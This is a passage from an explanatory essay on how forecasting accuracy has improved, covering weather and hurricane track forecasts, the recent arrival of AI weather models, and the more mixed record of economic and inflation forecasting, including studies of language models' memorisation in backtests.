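Suppose the forecast departures at three points are +100, −50 and 0 metres and the actual departures are +80, −100 and +20 metres. The numerator is 13,000 and the denominator is about 14,500, so the score is about 0.90.

This score already accounts for the baseline, since a forecast of ordinary seasonal weather has no departures and gets no credit. The score depends on the pattern of the departures but not their strength, so halving every forecast departure would leave it unchanged. If the forecast departures are as large on average as the real ones, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to a skill of $2r - 1$ against the long-run average. The usual threshold for a useful forecast, a correlation of 0.6, is then a skill of only 0.2, and the 0.8 that Bauer and colleagues call highly accurate is a skill of 0.6.

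Other records show a similar pace. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2002), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts for the northern hemisphere had gained about a day of lead time over the previous decade. Zhou and Toth (2020), in *On the Prospects for Improved Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, cite scores showing that forecasts 5, 7 and 10 days ahead in 2007 were as accurate as forecasts 3, 5 and 7 days ahead in 1987. For hurricane tracks, DeMaria (2020), in *The Impact of Tropical Cyclone Research on Operational Forecasting*, noted that forecasts 120 hours ahead in the 2010s were about as accurate as forecasts 36 hours ahead in the 1970s, a gain of three and a half days in about four decades.

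### Where the effort went

Bauer and colleagues credit most of the gain to better starting conditions, better treatment of processes too small for the model's grid, and running many forecasts at once.

A forecast's starting conditions depend on observations and on how forecasters combine them. The observing network includes more than 10,000 ground weather stations, about 1,000 balloon stations, 7,000 ships, 3,000 aircraft and about 230 satellites. The measurements are uneven, and many satellites record radiation rather than temperature or wind. Forecasters therefore begin with a short forecast from the previous cycle and compare it with observations from a window of several hours. They then adjust the model's state at the start of the window until its forecast for those hours fits the observations as closely as possible, giving less weight to the less reliable ones. This method, four-dimensional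 variational data assimilation, took more than ten years to develop. ECMWF adopted it in 1997, Météo-France in 2000, the UK's Met Office in 2004 and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009.

Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be clearly worse than those for the northern, because the south is mostly ocean and has few balloons or ground stations. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that southern forecasts improved as much in about three years as northern ones had in ten. By 2015 forecasts for the two hemispheres were almost equally accurate, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to better use of satellite data.

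Forecasters can also trace a failure to its source. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 went badly wrong over Europe because it misplaced a wave in the high-altitude winds. Researchers followed the wave back to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast with conditions in that region kept close to what had actually happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. Weather services can use reruns like this to learn where another instrument would help.

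The second line of work concerns clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a grid cell. Models represent their average effect on each cell with simplified formulas, which researchers have spent decades improving. The third is ensemble forecasting, in which forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states. The spread of the results indicates how much to trust the forecast, and the share of runs with rain at a given place gives a probability of rain there.

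### What each step costs in computing

All three lines of work need computers. ECMWF's model had grid cells 210 kilometres wide in 1979 and 9 kilometres wide in 2016. Each doubling of resolution takes about eight times as much computing, so that change alone implies an increase of about 13,000 times. Running an ensemble can multiply the computing needed by another 50 to 100.

Thompson and colleagues estimated how much this computing improved forecasts, using records from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US weather service. The average error in three-day forecasts of daily high and low temperatures fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The computing power that NOAA used for weather prediction grew by about 48% a year, or tenfold about every six years. Each tenfold increase was associated with a fall in error of about a third of a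 degree, and the fall was nearly the same whether the forecast was for three days ahead or seven.

At that growth rate, computing power rose by nearly eight factors of ten between 1972 and 2017. At a third of a degree for each factor of ten, the gain would be about 2.5 degrees, close to the 2.8 degrees that forecasters gained.

Steady error growth would produce this pattern. Modellers would like a global grid of 1 kilometre, which Thompson and colleagues estimate would need about 2,000 times as much computing. Computing power would take 19 years to grow that much at the historical rate, and on the fitted line the increase would reduce error by about 1.1 degrees. Weather services could afford such increases because computers kept getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues warn that if this stops, the cost of each step will rise as fast as the computing it needs.

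Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 94% of the variation in accuracy three days ahead and 73% seven days ahead. These percentages probably overstate computing's contribution, since other inputs grew over the same years, and they rest on only 18 to 22 observations. Thompson and colleagues respond that the causal evidence comes from engineering. For example, before NOAA buys a faster computer, it tests whether longer calculations give better forecasts. Such tests show that extra computing helps, but not how much of the past gain it produced. The sudden improvement in the southern hemisphere suggests that a large part came from observations and the methods for using them.

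### Did hurricane forecasts reach a plateau?

Hurricane track forecasts are a good case for learning to recognise a plateau, because experts thought they saw one and their judgement could be checked against the following seasons. The US National Hurricane Center measures track error as the distance between a storm's forecast position and its actual one. In the Atlantic, the average error three days ahead fell from about 300 nautical miles in 1990 to about 100 in 2016 (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). Landsea and Cangialosi, both of the Center, noted that if this trend continued in a straight line, forecasts would be perfect within a decade or two, so improvement had to slow at some point.

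They suspected that the gains had begun to level off. Atlantic track skill, measured against the simple baseline CLIPER5, had not improved between 2012 and 2016 at one, three or five days ahead. The trend in skill was flatter than in 22 of the previous 23 five-year periods at one day, 17 of 23 at three days, and 7 of 12 at five days, which is only slightly more than half. In the talk *Tropical Cyclone Prediction and Predictability*, the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel (2017) had similarly argued that track skill was close to the limit set by the predictability of the large-scale winds that carry the storms.

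Landsea and Cangialosi also estimated the limit to forecast accuracy. They assumed that forecasters could hardly reduce the error 12 hours ahead, since it came largely from uncertainty about where the storm's centre was. They then assumed that this error doubled with every further 40 hours of lead time, a rate that an earlier study had found by comparing successive forecasts. The resulting errors were slightly smaller than those of the time, and forecasters would reach them within about five seasons if the old trend continued. If the error doubled every 30 hours instead, Atlantic forecasts had already reached their limit.

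They also gave reasons for doubt. Five seasons were too few for a meaningful significance test. Many of the earlier flat periods fell in the 1990s, just before better global models brought large gains. A 1998 study had put the limit for three-day forecasts at an error of about 120 nautical miles, and forecasters had since done better than that.

A recent flat spell is also weaker evidence that progress has stopped than its rank suggests, because one of any 24 overlapping periods must be the flattest, and people ask the question when the latest period looks flat. The 12-hour floor also changed, from an average of 23 nautical miles in 2020–24 to 20 in 2025, when storms were slightly easier to follow. Doubling those figures every 40 hours gives a "limit" three days ahead of 65 and 57 nautical miles, respectively.

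Zhou and Toth replied with a model of the whole record instead of its last five years. They assumed that the error in the starting conditions grows by a constant factor for each day of lead time and shrinks by a constant factor for each year of research and investment. Fitted to the Atlantic seasons from 2001 to 2017, their estimate of the error in nautical miles, $t$ days ahead in year $y$, is roughly

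$$E = 28 \times 1.45^{\,t} \times 0.96^{\,y-2017}$$

The full model has four estimated parameters and accounted for 89% of the variation in the seasonal errors. It also fitted the 2018 and 2019 seasons, which were not used to estimate it. Error grows by 45% with each day of lead time, and it takes a little over nine years of 4% annual reductions to offset one day's growth, so forecasters gain about one day of lead time per decade. On this model, forecasts just over six days ahead in 2027 and just over eight days ahead in 2047 would be as accurate as five-day forecasts were in 2017.

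The projection assumed that investment would continue at its past rate and that errors would not start growing faster once they became small, as they do near an intrinsic limit. Zhou and Toth argued from simulations by Zhang and colleagues that this faster growth would not matter until starting errors had fallen to about a third of their size at the time, which would take more than 25 years if they fell by 4% a year.

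### What happened next

The Center's Atlantic track forecasts had a record year in 2024, which Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) described in *2024 NHC Verification Report Preview*. The forecasts set no records in 2025 but were more accurate than the average of the previous five years at every lead time. The table gives errors from the Center's report on the 2025 season by Cangialosi and colleagues, in nautical miles for tracks and knots for wind speed. Each cell gives the 2020–24 average, then the 2025 figure.

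| Forecast | Official error | Baseline error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 90, then 85 | 295, then 294 | 70%, then 71% |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 185, then 162 | 427, then 439 | 57%, then 63% |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 79, then 54 | 252, then 223 | 69%, then 76% |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 135, then 100 | 423, then 419 | 68%, then 76% |
| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days | 11, then 16 | 19, then 32 | 43%, then 50% |

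So the flat years were a pause, but the official forecasts did not return to their old pace of improvement. The three-day Atlantic error fell by about 4% a year between 1990 and 2016, and by less than 2% a year between 2016 and 2025. For 2025, Zhou and Toth's formula gives errors of about 62 nautical miles at three days and 130 at five, while the official errors were 85 and 162. The comparison is a little unfair to the official forecasts, because Zhou and Toth left out tropical depressions, the weakest storms, whose tracks are harder to forecast. Even so, Landsea and Cangialosi seem to have been right that progress had slowed, though not that it might be over.

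Forecasts for the eastern Pacific then went through the same cycle. The National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2024* reported little improvement there in recent years. The trends in error and skill had levelled off even with 2025 included, although that year's forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time from one to five days. Storms were easier to forecast than usual at most lead times, but not at five days, where the baseline error barely changed while the official error fell by a quarter.

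Forecasts of Atlantic wind speed were more skillful relative to the baseline in 2025 than in the previous five years, even though their error was 45% larger (last row of the table). Many of that year's storms strengthened very rapidly, and the baseline's error rose by 65%.

### The arrival of AI models

The Center first used AI models in its live operations in 2025. One of them, from Google DeepMind, had the lowest Atlantic track errors up to three days ahead. On the same forecasts, its average three-day error was 66 nautical miles, against 81 for the official forecast, 103 for ECMWF's physics-based model and 129 for the main US model, the Global Forecast System. An error of 66 is close to what we would expect if the pre-2016 trend had continued. At five days, DeepMind's model was slightly less accurate than the official forecast in the Atlantic, though that comparison covers only 59 forecasts.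 In the eastern Pacific it was much more accurate, with a five-day error of 87 nautical miles against 112.

The official forecast blends models with human judgment, so a new model can improve it. It is usually less accurate in years when the US model performs poorly. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that the US model's five-day error in 2025 was its highest in 20 years. The official errors that year were still below average. AI models may have helped, though nobody has measured how much.

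The lead grew in 2026. The hurricane specialist Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, through 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific had errors up to 30% lower than the official forecasts. If errors grow by 45% a day, a 30% reduction adds nearly a day of lead time, which takes about a decade at the usual pace of progress. Similarly, AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the model, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in August, makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

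The comparison has two limitations. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only ten named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic in 2026, so the busier Pacific probably supplied most of the cases. The Center's forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy by changing their forecasts gradually, because officials who must decide on evacuations cannot follow a forecast that swings every six hours. DeepMind's model had by far the lowest errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, but its early forecasts changed far more from one to the next than the Center's did.

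AI models also differ widely in accuracy. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), written after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf coast in October, again ranked DeepMind's model ahead of other AI models. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025, but its wind speed forecasts were worse than the simple baseline because it badly underestimated strong storms. ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the wind speed error to a third of its previous size when applied to the 2025 storms.

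AI models make smaller track errors than physics-based models, though they begin from much the same observations. Zhou and Toth had concluded that physics-based models added no noticeable error to track forecasts, and that all the error came from the starting conditions. Either the physics-based models were adding error, or the AI models have learned to allow for typical mistakes in the starting conditions. In both cases, the information available in 2016 would probably have supported better forecasts than anyone was making. The plateau that Landsea and Cangialosi saw was the practical limit of one family of methods, which is easy to mistake for the intrinsic limit when errors have stopped falling for a while.

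### A cheap jump built on old effort

AI forecasts take very little computing to produce. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam and colleagues (2023) trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. It could then produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time that they checked. Measured by the computing used for each forecast, this seems to break the old rule that every step in accuracy takes ten times as much computing.

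But most of the effort had gone in earlier. GraphCast learned from data for 1979 to 2017 in an archive called ERA5. To build the archive, ECMWF ran the surviving observations from those decades through one modern version of its physics-based model and data assimilation system. This produced a consistent hourly record of the whole atmosphere, including places where nobody was measuring. GraphCast's training data therefore depend on the satellites, model physics and assimilation methods that produced the day-per-decade trend. GraphCast also needs a starting state for each new forecast, which comes from the same expensive system, so a weather service that closed its observing network and kept only the AI model would soon have poor forecasts.

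DeepMind trained its hurricane model on reconstructed weather and on records of nearly 5,000 storms from the previous 45 years. Specialists compile such records by hand. After each season, the Center's staff review all the evidence and settle on a "best track" for every storm, which gives its position and wind speed every six hours. Zhou and Toth estimated that these positions were within about 11 nautical miles of the truth in 2017, compared with more than 20 in 2001. The storm records probably explain why DeepMind's model is good at forecasting wind speed and ECMWF's was not, since the grid cells of the weather archive are too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds.

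AI models forecast large-scale weather well even when trained on coarse archives, which lack the fast-growing small disturbances of the real atmosphere. It is unclear how long they can keep improving. They may have taken only a few years to learn most of what can be learned from four decades of data, and further gains may again depend on better observations.

### What makes weather a favourable case

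Few other subjects reward effort as regularly as weather forecasting, but weather forecasters have advantages that do not depend on effort. One is that they know the governing laws. In the early twentieth century, the meteorologists Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to calculate future weather. The equations were already familiar, but forecasters lacked data and computers. A group in Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, but these were hindcasts of past weather. Forecasters in Stockholm produced the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954. Every increase in computing since then has gone into solving known equations in more detail. AI models do not solve the equations when they make a forecast, but they learned from an archive produced partly by solving them.

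Weather forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. Bauer and colleagues see an advantage over many other sciences in being able to score forecasts against the whole world's weather every day, so a weather service can soon see whether a change helped. Even for hurricanes, which are rare, the Center issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, a season with fewer than usual, and each covered several lead times. Someone forecasting when a technology will arrive may wait ten years for a single result.

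Forecasts also don't affect the weather, whereas competitors or governments might adapt to better forecasting. Apart from slow changes in the climate, the relations between weather conditions that held in 1979 still hold, which is why a model trained on four decades of past weather can forecast next week's.

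## Economic forecasting records: more effort without clear gains

Economic forecasters lack most of weather forecasters' advantages, but they have been forecasting output growth and inflation since the 1950s. Their record therefore shows what effort can achieve in a field without known laws.

The effort put into economic forecasting grew. Zarnowitz (1992), in *On Short-Term Predictions of General Economic Conditions*, reports that membership of the US National Association of Business Economists rose from 322 in 1959 to 3,491 in 1983. Most members used forecasts of the whole economy rather than making them, and Zarnowitz put the number of regular forecasters at 200 to 250. Forecasters also gained cheaper computing, models that covered hundreds of variables, and regular surveys of each other's predictions.

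### Year-ahead forecasts since the 1950s

Economists often measure forecast accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. On this measure, US forecasts made at the end of one year for the next hardly improved. The president's Council of Economic Advisers' forecasts of real (inflation-adjusted) output growth were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points in 1962–76 and 1.0 in 1969–89. Zarnowitz compared several sets of forecasts for periods between 1959 and 1989 and found average errors of 1.0 to 1.6 points for growth and 0.6 to 1.4 points for inflation.

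The same forecasts look better when compared with a baseline. Zarnowitz compared the median answer in a quarterly survey of professional forecasters with the average of the previous four years. When his results are converted to the skill score used for weather forecasts, the survey's skill on real growth rose from 0.73 in 1969–79 to 0.81 in 1980–89. Its skill on inflation rose from 0.14 to 0.85, but mostly because inflation fell steeply in the early 1980s, which left the four-year average far too high. Against the previous year's inflation rate, a more sensible baseline, skill rose from 0.04 to 0.45. So forecasters did improve on the 1970s, when oil shocks had made them look especially bad.

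Fildes and Stekler (1999) reviewed the American and British evidence in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting* and left open whether forecasts had become more accurate. One study they cite found that a University of Michigan model had become steadily more accurate from the 1950s to the 1980s, relative to how much growth varied. Another, on 13 European countries, found no improvement after the same adjustment. The UK Treasury's inflation forecasts show why such adjustments matter. Their average error fell from 3.0 percentage points in the 1970s to 0.65 in 1993–96, but average inflation also fell, from 13.9% to 2.7%, so the error stayed at a little under a quarter of the inflation rate.

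In *Has the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, Heilemann and Stekler (2012) scored year-ahead forecasts from 1967 to 2010 by the government, two expert bodies and the OECD. They concluded that growth forecasts became more accurate in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned to their 1970s level of accuracy. The OECD's average error, for example, was 1.4 percentage points in the 1970s, 1.0 in the 1980s, 0.9 in the 1990s and 1.2 in 2000–2010. The rise after the 1990s came from 2009, when the OECD forecast a 1% fall in output and output fell by 5%. Without that year, its average error for 2000–2010 would have been 0.9, the same as in the 1990s. Because one recession can change the average this much, these records are too short to show slow gains or losses with confidence.

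### Smaller errors, less skill

The US economy was unusually calm from about 1984 until the financial crisis of 2008, a period economists call the Great Moderation. Forecast errors fell, as expected in a calmer economy, but forecasters' advantage over simple rules also shrank.

The staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prepare a detailed forecast for each meeting at which officials set interest rates. Christina and David Romer showed in 2000 that the staff's forecasts up to 1991 were more accurate than those of commercial forecasters, and they credited the large number of specialists the Fed employed. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) extended the comparison to 2001. Its baseline forecasts were the average of the last four quarters for inflation and the average rate up to the time of the forecast for growth. The table shows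 results for forecasts of a single quarter one year ahead, with root mean squared error (RMSE) in percentage points at annual rates.

| Forecast | RMSE, 1974–91 | RMSE, 1992–2001 | Skill, 1974–91 | Skill, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, baseline | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflation, Fed staff | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Inflation, private survey | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| Growth, baseline | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
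| Growth, Fed staff | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| Growth, private survey | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

Every forecaster's error fell, but so did their skill. By the 1990s, predicting the average growth rate would have beaten the year-ahead growth forecasts of both the Fed's staff and the private survey. The later period covers only 40 quarters, and the Fed's remaining skill on inflation could be luck, but its staff's growth forecasts were worse than this baseline by more than chance would easily explain. Stock and Watson had found much the same pattern for statistical models of inflation.

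D'Agostino and Whelan explain how this can happen with a simple model in which this quarter's value depends partly on the last one:

$$y_t = \rho\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\rho$ measures persistence and $\varepsilon_t$ is the new shock. A forecaster can predict a share $\rho^2$ of the variation one quarter ahead. For inflation, $\rho$ fell from 0.84 before 1992 to 0.32 afterwards, so the predictable share fell from about 71% to 10%. Smaller shocks reduce all forecast errors, including the baseline's, while lower persistence reduces the part of the movement that a good forecaster could have predicted.

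Tulip (2005), in *Has Output Become More Predictable?*, found that the gains in output forecasts also disappeared at longer lead times. Tulip divided the Fed staff's mean squared errors after 1984 by those from before 1984, and did the same for the variance of output growth.

| Growth over | Squared forecast error after 1984, as a share of earlier level | Variance of growth after 1984, as a share of earlier level |
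|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 39% | 18% |
| 4 quarters | 37% | 20% |
| 6 quarters | 64% | 33% |
| 7 quarters | 104% | 28% |
| 8 quarters | 319% | 31% |

The economy became much calmer over every span, but forecasts of growth over nearly two years did not improve. That result, in the last row, is weak evidence because the Fed had made only four such forecasts before 1984 and may have been lucky with them. A single recession also affects the results for the shorter spans. In May 1974 the Fed staff expected output to grow by 1.8% over four quarters, but it fell by 6.1%. Without the errors from that recession, the figure for four quarters rises from 37% to 61%.

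Reifschneider and Tulip (2019), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, found that the Fed, other official bodies and private forecasters were about equally accurate. Once the record included the 2008 crisis, their estimate of the typical error changed little for inflation but rose considerably for output and unemployment, so the smaller errors of the Great Moderation did not last.

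### How far ahead, and how seldom a recession

Breitung and Knüppel (2021), in *How Far Can We Forecast?*, tested how far ahead forecasts remain more accurate than the average of the series. Using surveys of professional forecasters, they found that forecasts of the main economic variables carried hardly any information beyond two to four quarters. The UK Treasury's inflation forecasts for 1971–96 had a similar limit. Fildes and Stekler report that these forecasts were comfortably more accurate than a no-change rule up to a year ahead, but less accurate than the rule for the second year taken alone.

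Forecasters tend to miss recessions, the events planners would most like to know about in advance. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Only five of the 153 recessions appeared in the average private forecast by April of the year before. In Zarnowitz's American data, the private survey's average error on real growth was 0.8 points in years of expansion and 2.1 in years of contraction. In 1970, 1974 and 1982, the survey's forecasters expected growth but output fell. Heilemann and Stekler found that the two German expert bodies failed to predict any of the five recessions in their period.

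Part of this failure comes from forecasting growth as a single number. Recessions occurred in about one in ten of the country-years that An and colleagues studied. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average, 1.5% growth. If output then falls, the forecast counts as a missed recession, though reporting the 30% chance would have conveyed the risk. But this defence applies only to early forecasts. An and colleagues found that forecasters underestimated the depth of recessions by a wide margin until the year was almost over, when much of the evidence was already available.

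### Unpredictable shocks and slow learning

The simplest explanation is that the economy suffers shocks that nobody can foresee. Forecasters who use different theories and methods do tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Around 90% of British forecasters overpredicted growth in 1990–92, according to Fildes and Stekler. Zarnowitz sorted the American survey's members by their main method, from informal judgment to statistical models, and found differences in accuracy too small to matter. However, the average of the members' forecasts was more accurate than most members' own forecasts.

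To estimate how much of the error came from outside events, Heilemann and Stekler took a model that a German research institute used for real forecasts and gave it the actual figures for world trade, interest rates, the oil price and other inputs that forecasters normally have to guess. For 1980–89, the model missed growth by an average of 0.6 percentage points, about 60% of the size of the forecasters' own errors. It missed inflation by 0.4 points, about the same as most of the forecasters. Perfect knowledge of those inputs would therefore have left more than half of the error on growth and done little to improve most inflation forecasts. However, the test covered only one model, which had the advantage of being fitted to data that included the years it was predicting.

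Large forecast errors are also more common than most error ranges imply. In *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, Harvey and Newbold (2000) found that US forecasters' errors had fatter tails than a bell curve. Tulip calculated that an error as large as the one in 1974 would occur once in 34,000 forecasts under a bell curve. With the tails that Harvey and Newbold found for growth and inflation, it would occur about once in 350.

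But some errors were avoidable. US forecasters underpredicted growth every year from 1996 to 2000, by about two percentage points on average. Schuh (2001), in *An Evaluation of Recent Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, showed that they had long tended to expect too little growth when inflation and interest rates were low, as they were in those years. Correcting for this tendency would have removed half to two-thirds of the error, though that estimate is generous because Schuh measured the tendency on data that included those years.

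Schuh suspected that the remainder, up to one point a year, reflected a change in the structure of the economy. Productivity had begun to grow faster, but forecasters did not revise their estimates of its trend until about 2000. Economists later credited much of the faster growth to computers. Forecasters missed the economic effect of a technology that was already widely used, because its effect on the trend became clear only after several years of data.

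### Poor data and weak incentives

Forecasters must also work from early statistics that agencies later revise, and these revisions change how accurate the forecasts appear. Fildes and Stekler report that the same set of forecasts of US output growth for 1971–76 had an average error of 1.86 points when measured against the figures available in 1976, but 1.55 points against those available in 1985.

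Better statistics would mainly improve estimates of the current state of the economy, and even perfect data would leave most of the year-ahead forecast error in place. In Zarnowitz's data, the first official estimates of annual growth and inflation differed from the revised ones by about 0.4 percentage points on average, while forecast errors averaged about 1.1. If data errors are independent of the other sources of forecast error, their squares add, so data errors of this size would account for only about an eighth of the squared forecast error.

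Forecasters may also have incentives to be less accurate. Schuh cites evidence that some seek publicity, which rewards unusual predictions, and that forecasters became more extreme and less accurate as their reputations grew. A later study could not reproduce the second finding in a survey that keeps its forecasters anonymous, as one would expect if reputation was the cause. Such incentives explain why individual forecasters differ, but not the errors they share. In 1996–2000 nearly all of them underpredicted growth, both in the anonymous survey and in the *Wall Street Journal*, which named them.

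The Fed's record is the most direct evidence on whether a larger staff improves forecasts. If the Fed's advantage had come from the size of its staff, it should have lasted through the 1990s, but it faded for forecasts a year ahead. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that the staff had known better than outsiders how much inflation their superiors would tolerate. Private forecasters caught up when the Fed began to announce and explain its decisions. The staff kept their lead on inflation in the current quarter, with a skill of 0.38 against 0.15 for the survey. Those forecasts benefit from patient work, such as following monthly releases and noting that a state has changed its sales tax.

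### When good policy makes forecasts look bad

Central banks act on their forecasts, which may explain much of the loss of forecasting skill. The economist Milton Friedman compared the Fed to a thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly moves. Someone who studied only the indoor temperature would find nothing to predict, even though the thermostat constantly responds to the weather.

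The argument can be put in a formula. Let next year's inflation be

$$\pi = \pi^* + s + x + \varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the central bank's target, $s$ is the pressure on prices that forecasters can see coming, $x$ is the effect of interest rates and $\varepsilon$ is a surprise. If the bank ignores the forecast, $x$ is zero. Suppose that $s$ has a variance of 3 and $\varepsilon$ a variance of 1. Inflation then has a variance of 4, the best forecast has a mean squared error of 1, and its skill against the long-run average is 0.75. Now suppose that the bank sets interest rates so that $x = -s$. Inflation equals the target plus the surprise, and the best forecast is the target itself. The mean squared error is still 1, but the skill is zero. The forecasters know exactly as much as before, and the bank has used all of it.

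D'Agostino and Whelan similarly argue that before the 1990s, much of the movement in inflation was predictable only to insiders at the Fed, and that the disappearance of that movement helped make the economy calmer.

The records partly support the argument. In the formula, policy reduces the variation in inflation but doesn't change the forecast error. Tulip's figures for growth over seven quarters fit this, since the variance fell by 72% while the squared errors stayed the same. Over shorter spans the errors also fell, so the shocks must have become smaller. Interest rates take roughly six to 18 months to work, so policy should reduce forecasting skill more a year ahead than in the current quarter. This happened for inflation, where the Fed's skill fell from 0.62 to 0.24 a year ahead but only from 0.56 to 0.38 for the current quarter. For growth, however, current-quarter skill fell from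 0.62 to 0.13, which is harder to attribute to policy.

Good policy cannot explain negative skill either. If policy worked like a perfect thermostat, skill would fall to zero, and forecasters who understood this would predict the average. In the 1990s the Fed's staff instead predicted swings in growth that did not happen. Tulip found that growth over two years in that decade tended to be low when the staff had expected it to be high. The late recognition of recessions also does not fit the thermostat argument, because by the last months of a year policy can no longer affect that year's output.

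Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) argue in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* that poor inflation forecasts in calm times do not show that a model is bad. If a strong central bank keeps inflation steady, even a good model should be unable to predict its remaining movements. Periods when policy failed to hold inflation steady are more informative about a model's forecasting ability.

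### The inflation miss of 2021–23

Such a period began in 2021. Inflation in rich countries rose to its highest level in decades after the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices further. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts from 2014 to 2023 with two simple rules. One assumes inflation will stay at its latest rate, and the other is an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own recent values. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

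| Lead time and forecast | 2014–18 | 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|
| One year, Bank of England | 0.87 | 2.39 |
| One year, autoregression | 1.09 | 2.80 |
| One year, latest rate | 1.32 | 3.09 |
| Two years, Bank of England | 0.92 | 3.06 |
| Two years, autoregression | 1.34 | 3.04 |
| Two years, latest rate | 2.03 | 3.57 |

The Bank's errors one year ahead nearly tripled, but they stayed smaller than those of the simple rules. Two years ahead, the Bank's advantage over the autoregression disappeared. A few quarters accounted for most of the deterioration. The Bank underpredicted inflation a year ahead by an average of 1.4 points in 2019–23, but its median error was a slight overprediction. These comparisons are also uncertain because each period has only 20 quarters and errors are correlated from one quarter to the next. Coroneo found that the Bank's lead in the later years was statistically clear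 when errors were weighted in proportion to their size, but less clear when they were squared.

The Bank's long-range inflation forecasts stayed close to its 2% target because it expected its own policy to bring inflation back to that level. This approach follows the thermostat argument, and it works as long as policy can offset the shock in time. The Bank also assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, which was repeatedly lower than the rates it went on to set. That error cannot explain why its inflation forecasts were too low, because assuming lower interest rates would normally raise the forecasts.

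The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. His 2024 review found that the Bank's errors were barely distinguishable from those of outside forecasters and that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable" in the circumstances. Coroneo compared the Bank with a panel of about 30 professional forecasters and found broadly the same. Bernanke also found that the Bank's forecasting software was badly out of date. He urged the Bank to invest in the software and to record each judgment its staff added to the models. Those records might help the Bank learn from its mistakes. But forecasters elsewhere, with their own tools, had missed the same rise in prices, so better software alone would probably not have predicted it.

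### Machine learning and language models

Machine-learning methods can search hundreds of economic series for patterns that a person would not think to test. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) used them to forecast US inflation for 1990–2015. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was consistently more accurate than simple statistical rules, with a mean squared error as much as 30% lower. This was a hindcast, however, so the researchers already knew which periods were difficult to forecast.

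Small advantages in information can decide comparisons of forecasts. Zarnowitz reports a test of a statistical model that predicts several economic series from their recent values. When the model had data only up to the previous quarter, it ranked sixth out of nine sets of forecasts of US real growth. When it also had the current quarter's figures, which no one had at the time, its average error fell by a fourth and it ranked first, ahead of the survey of professionals.

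*Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2024) used Google's PaLM model to forecast US inflation for 2019–23 as if from earlier dates. PaLM's errors were smaller than those of a survey of professional forecasters in most years and at almost all lead times. But its training text covered much of that period, so it may have included information about the inflation surge the model was supposed to predict.

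*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact values of major economic indicators from the years before their training ended. Telling a model to use only information from before a given date did not stop it from drawing on what it remembered. Hiding names and dates did not solve the problem either, since models could often work out from a few clues what the text described. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that models tended to blend the first published figure for a quarter with later revisions, so a model asked to imitate a past forecaster may start from better data than that forecaster had.

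A fair test must use quarters that ended after the model's training did, and these accumulate slowly. Two years give eight forecasts. By Wheatcroft's formula for small samples, a model exactly as good as its baseline has an expected skill score of −0.33 after eight independent forecasts. Developers usually replace a model before it has a longer record. Researchers can collect evidence faster by asking about many countries and series at once, although a shock such as a jump in energy prices affects them all together.

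The Fed's record suggests that AI forecasters are most likely to gain an advantage in forecasting the current quarter. The Fed's staff kept their lead only there. The work consists of quickly reading many small reports and adding them up, which language models can do at a fraction of the cost. Reading more reports may help much less with forecasts a year ahead, where the staff's lead disappeared.

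## Experiments in geopolitical forecasting: what training, teams and selection add

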